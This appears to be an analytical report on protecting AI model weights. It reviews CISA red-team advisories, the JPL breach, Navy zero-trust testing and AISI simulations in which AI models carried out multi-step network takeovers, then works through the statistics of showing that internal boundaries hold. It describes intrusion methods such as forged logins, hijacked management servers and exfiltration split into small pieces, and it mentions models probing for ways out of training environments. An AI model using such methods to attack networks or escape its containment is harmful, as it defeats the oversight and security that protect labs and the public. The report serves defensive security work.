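| Operator A, several sites, 2022 (AA23-059A) | Phishing emails | Neither of two target systems, but three workstations connected to them | One target asked for a second login factor; time ran out on the other | Almost nothing in three months |
| Federal civilian agency, 2023 (AA24-193A) | Unpatched web server, then a phishing email | An entire server enclave, then the agency's most sensitive Windows servers | The Windows network from the enclave, until the team found Windows passwords by another route | The security center had not after five months |
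| Operator B (AA24-326A) | Hidden access that an earlier tester had probably left on a web server | Six sensitive systems through one management server, and others later | The subnet with industrial equipment; the team found no path | Partly, after a warning from CISA |
| JPL, a real intrusion discovered in April 2018 | An external user's account | Two of three main networks | One main network; the investigation was still open in 2019 | After about ten months |
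| US Navy's Flank Speed, 2023 and 2024 | Testers working openly with the defenders | No count published | No count published | No count published |

### The outer network

In all three of its published tests, CISA's team took over the identity directory, the database of accounts and permissions that a Windows network relies on. This took about two weeks at Operator B. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the advisory on that operator, adds that gaining access to the directory is not unusual in most CISA engagements, and that the agency rarely finds defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively. Because this statement covers more than the three published tests, it is the closest CISA's advisories come to a general rate, though CISA gives no number.

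The team found no easily exploitable service on any of Operator A's more than three million internet addresses, so it turned to phishing and gained access through two of the first seven employees it wrote to. At Operator B, the team wrote to 13 employees. One ran the malicious files, but a security product unknown to the team blocked them. The team then found an old flaw in a web server, which led it to the hidden access. Operator B's security staff had already reported the flaw, but management had accepted the risk.

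These results support the assumption behind enclaves that a capable intruder will usually get control of the office network. They provide less evidence about the inner boundary, which a lab would be relying on.

### Management systems that crossed every boundary

Firewalls separated Operator A's sites and the subnets within them. All of them allowed traffic from a central server that installs software on the company's machines to its counterparts at other sites, and CISA's red team used that server to move between sites. At one site, only the servers that run the identity directory could reach a private subnet. The team already controlled the directory, so it entered the subnet through those servers.

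The team could also impersonate almost anyone. The directory uses the secret of one special account to issue login tickets, and Operator A had not changed that account's password in more than ten years. An old secret still works for anyone who has copied it, which is also why Microsoft's 2016 signing key was dangerous.

Operator B's sensitive systems were in six separate address ranges. One management server, which configured other machines automatically, held a key with full rights on a system in each range. An intruder who took over that server could cross all six boundaries shown on the network diagram.

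The red team had fewer boundaries to cross at the federal agency. A former employee had left a file of passwords on an open file share, and the passwords of two powerful accounts had not changed in over eight years. With those accounts, the team took over the directory and confirmed access to the agency's most sensitive servers. CISA reports that none of these servers had any noticeable extra protection. The team then followed the agency's trust relationships with other federal organizations and broke into a machine at one of them.

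A lab's cluster scheduler, build pipeline and device management software can each reach across internal boundaries, so a lab that counts its boundaries should also count how many a single management server can open.

### What stopped the team

Operator A kept its two target systems in separate networks, and their administrators used workstations with local firewalls. The team nevertheless gained full control of three workstations connected to the targets. When it tried to log in to a target from one of them, the login required a one-time code. The forged tickets and stolen passwords that had worked everywhere else did not help, apparently because the directory could not supply the code. This is the clearest case in the three tests of a check that still worked after the identity system had failed.

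The other target held only because the test ended. Its administrator's workstation had an open, authenticated connection to the gateway in front of the target, and the team planned to use that connection without logging in again. CISA considered the plan viable, and the first LastPass intruder had similarly avoided a second factor by waiting for an employee to log in. This result is therefore weak evidence that the boundary worked.

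At the federal agency, the team controlled every server in an enclave running the Solaris operating system but could not get from there into the Windows network, because the two used separate accounts. CISA found the network segmentation insufficient, and once the team had Windows passwords from access it gained by phishing, it showed that it could move between the two environments undetected. CISA thought a patient intruder could probably have guessed a Windows password from inside the enclave, since several accounts had weak ones. By contrast, the team couldn't crack any of the 610 service account passwords it obtained at Operator A, or the 115 it tried at Operator B, and CISA says that strong passwords slowed the team at Operator A.

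The strongest evidence of a boundary holding comes from Operator B's subnet of industrial equipment, to which the team found no path. The team had also taken over workstations that administrators used on various sensitive networks, and waited several weeks for someone to bring one into the subnet. It lost access to those machines without seeing a connection from inside. However, it reached the screen operators use to watch the equipment, using an operator's saved credentials. It did not go further, partly because time was short. An intruder in a lab could be in a similar position, able to send questions to a model through a researcher's account but not to reach the weights.

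### What the defenders saw

At the end of its tests on the two operators, CISA's team deliberately carried out detectable activity to see whether anyone would respond. It staged 13 such events at Operator A, including creating a new administrator account and sending 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. Ten drew no response. Of the other three, one led someone to isolate a machine, one ended when antivirus software removed a malicious file, and one was a simulated ransomware attack that four employees reported.

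The federal agency failed partly because of how it was organized. Its security software quarantined several of the team's tools, but nobody reviewed the alerts every day. System administrators noticed odd behavior and investigated it for weeks without telling the security center. The team could watch them collect evidence on machines it controlled, and it reinstalled its access elsewhere.

Operator B did better after CISA told it about the vulnerable web server. Its defenders cut the red team back to four machines, and they detected the takeover of the management server because someone was using its key at unusual times and for unusual durations. However, they detected it a week after the red team had shown the test's organizers that it had full control of the sensitive systems. Shutting down the server would also have stopped hundreds of other systems. A lab that suspects its cluster scheduler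 has been compromised would face much the same choice.

The organizers later told Operator B's defenders to stop blocking the team and only watch, so that the test could continue. The test is difficult to score as a success for either side because CISA's warning helped the defenders and this order helped the team.

All three networks let out data that their owners would have wanted to stop. At Operator B, a web proxy probably blocked the team's first attempt to send out 1 gigabyte, but the team then sent it in 100-megabyte pieces. The operator cut the connection hours later. A limit on the size of each transfer does not cap bandwidth, since the illustrative 2-terabyte weight file would fit into 20,000 such pieces. At the federal agency, a bug in one of the team's own tools sent out 8 gigabytes in one afternoon without raising an alarm. If the afternoon lasted five hours, the average rate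 was about 3.6 megabits per second, at which the weight file would take 52 days to send.

### JPL and the Navy

JPL had been dividing its network for years before the intrusion that the NASA auditors examined. After a theft of 22 gigabytes in 2009, it introduced segmentation throughout the network. Two years later, intruders gained full access to 18 servers that supported key missions and took 87 gigabytes in two weeks. JPL added more segmentation after another incident in 2014. In March 2017 it began moving to a layout of separate zones, and the next major intruder got in around the middle of that year.

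This intruder used an external user's account to enter through the gateway that JPL's partners share. JPL had not segmented the gateway's environment to limit partners to their approved systems, so the intruder could move beyond the gateway. The auditors also found that JPL's inventory of connected devices was incomplete, and rules about which machines may communicate can't cover unlisted ones.

Only about 500 megabytes left JPL in the ten months, too little for a bandwidth cap to have slowed the theft noticeably. NASA nevertheless had to disconnect several spaceflight systems from JPL's network because it could no longer be sure of their data. Of the auditors' ten recommendations, NASA management rejected only the one calling for a formal program to search for undetected intruders.

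The JPL intrusion is a single known failure, so it has the same bias as the other intrusions. The Navy's result has the opposite bias. The Defense Department divides zero trust into 152 activities, 91 at the target level and 61 at the advanced level. According to PEO Digital, the Navy's Flank Speed met all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones in spring 2024, after two months of preparation and a month of testing. The department's chief zero trust officer said the result showed that such defenses work very effectively against the latest attacks.

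That claim goes further than the published numbers support. Each activity is an item on a checklist, and the testers relied partly on demonstrations of the service to check items off. The exercise was a purple-team test, in which attackers and defenders work together, so surprise played little part. PEO Digital doesn't report how many attacks the testers attempted or how many crossed a boundary, so a score of 60 out of 61 doesn't mean that Flank Speed stops 98% of attacks. The result does show that an organization with over 560,000 users can put these controls into service. The Navy built Flank Speed from scratch in 2021, so a lab building a new enclave may find this result more encouraging than the record of older networks.

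These exercises also don't show how much segmentation contributes by itself. Neither CISA nor the Navy sent comparable attackers against the same network with and without its inner rules, as a controlled study would. Who paid for such a study would also matter, since a company that sells segmentation would have an interest in the results for its own product. Microsoft had the same kind of interest in the Navy's tests. A Defense Department office sponsored them, but Microsoft was among the testers, and Flank Speed runs on its products.

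### A model attacks a simulated company

Tests on a simulated network are easier to repeat. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones" to measure how well AI models carry out long attacks. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Both were still improving when they reached the spending limit for each attempt, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

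The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Even this low success rate may matter, because Moonshot has since released the model's weights, so people can run it unmonitored.

The results show that such models can complete the attack, but ten attempts per model are too few to rank them reliably. Mythos Preview's three successes are consistent with any true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and the other model's one success with any rate from under 1% to 45%. If the two models were equally capable, Mythos Preview would still have had three or more of the four successes about 29% of the time.

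These results also don't transfer to a weight enclave. The evaluators gave both models initial access to a deliberately vulnerable network with no active defenders or defensive tools, and they didn't penalize actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but says it cannot tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed an AISI simulation of an industrial plant, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure does not show that industrial equipment is harder to attack.

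If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and removing the attacker at each of the 32 steps, he would get through them all only about 19% of the time. If he would otherwise succeed in 30% of attempts, his success rate would drop to about 6%. This assumes that each step offers a separate chance of detection, which is optimistic if the defenders are blind to a whole type of activity, as they were in CISA's exercise. Still, the calculation suggests that fairly weak monitoring would greatly reduce the success rate of a long attack, provided someone acts on the alarms.

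AISI planned to build simulations with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Evaluators could also use these simulations for the missing controlled study, since they can run the same model many times against the same network with the network's internal rules on or off.

### What a clean record proves

Five red teams failing to reach a lab's weights is only limited evidence of a strong boundary. If intruders of that quality got through 45% of the time, the chance that all five would fail is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Five clean tests therefore rule out a crossing rate above 45% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out lower rates at that confidence level.

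If none of *n* tests breached a boundary, the 95% upper confidence bound on the breach rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Tests without a crossing | Highest true crossing rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A lab would need about 300 tests with no crossings to show a crossing rate below 1%. For a secret that the lab can't replace after a theft, even 1% per serious attempt might be too high if several groups try every year. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success would be roughly 10%.

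The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real attacks, and both assumptions favor the lab. Five teams that use the same methods will miss the same flaw. A three-month test measures only what an intruder can do in three months, and the plan that CISA's team didn't have time to carry out at Operator A would probably have taken only a little longer. If a lab repairs what each team finds, its security improves, but the earlier results no longer describe the current network.

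### Barriers that share a weakness

Labs put several barriers in a row, hoping to stop more intruders than tests of any single barrier would suggest. If intruders get through each of three independent barriers 30% of the time, they get through all three 2.7% of the time (0.3³). With the eight independent layers that RAND wants at SL5, the figure would be about one in 15,000.

This calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. Suppose instead that all three rely on the same login system, and that an intruder takes over that system in 25% of attempts, which opens all of them. In the other attempts, the intruder has about a 7% chance of crossing each barrier, independently of the others. Each barrier still fails about 30% of the time, but all three fail together in about 25% of attempts, roughly nine times the rate calculated for independent barriers. If taking over the login system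 were the only way through and each barrier still failed 30% of the time, all three would fail together in 30% of attempts.

A lab can't tell these two situations apart by testing its barriers one at a time, because each barrier looks equally strong in both. It has to test the whole chain from the office network inward, or give the testers control of the login system and see which barriers still hold. The second test saves time because the testers don't have to break in first, and it directly applies RAND's test for an independent layer.

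CISA's tests suggest that internal boundaries often fail once an attacker controls the identity directory. The red team took over the directory in every test, then crossed most of the internal boundaries it met by using forged logins, stolen passwords or a management server. The federal agency it tested had moved most of its incident response into a separate domain with its own accounts and only one-way trust, but the team found a likely route into that domain through an identity management server it had already compromised.

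### What the record supports for each class of attacker

CISA has not published its red team's budgets, so placing the team on RAND's scale takes some guesswork. The team worked for three to five months, mostly using phishing, known flaws and other people's careless mistakes, and said its aim at the federal agency was to imitate a state attacker. Its methods and timescale seem closest to OC3, which also involves operations of several months.

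| Attacker class | Closest evidence | Crossing rate it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | AI models that completed AISI's undefended simulation after receiving network access | None |
| OC2, professional opportunists | The same simulation | None |
| OC3, criminal syndicates | CISA's three tests | Outer network: probably more than half. Sensitive inner systems: two of three organizations lost at least one, which fits any rate from 9% to 99% |
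| OC3, insiders | Single cases such as the CIA theft; no test here began with an insider's access | None |
| OC4, ordinary state operations | Single known successes, such as Microsoft in 2023 and possibly JPL | None |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | Nothing public | None |

The range for OC3 is wide because it rests on tests at only three organizations. Those tests covered ordinary internal boundaries, some of them badly neglected, and a lab's enclave is likely to be stronger than the federal agency's unprotected servers. Public tests don't support any estimate of how often weight enclaves themselves hold, against any class of attacker. A claim that an enclave stops 95% of state intrusions, or almost none, would have to rest on a judgment about its design.

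Human teams will be slow to produce better estimates of how often boundaries hold. Thirty tests of three months each would occupy one team for seven and a half years. Automated attackers are much faster, and OpenAI has already used groups of its own models to look for ways out of its training environments. However, repeated runs of one model against one network are not independent tests, because the model may overlook the same route every time. A lab could reduce this problem by using different models and human teams, and by varying the starting point between runs, for example from a stolen laptop to a compromised administrator.
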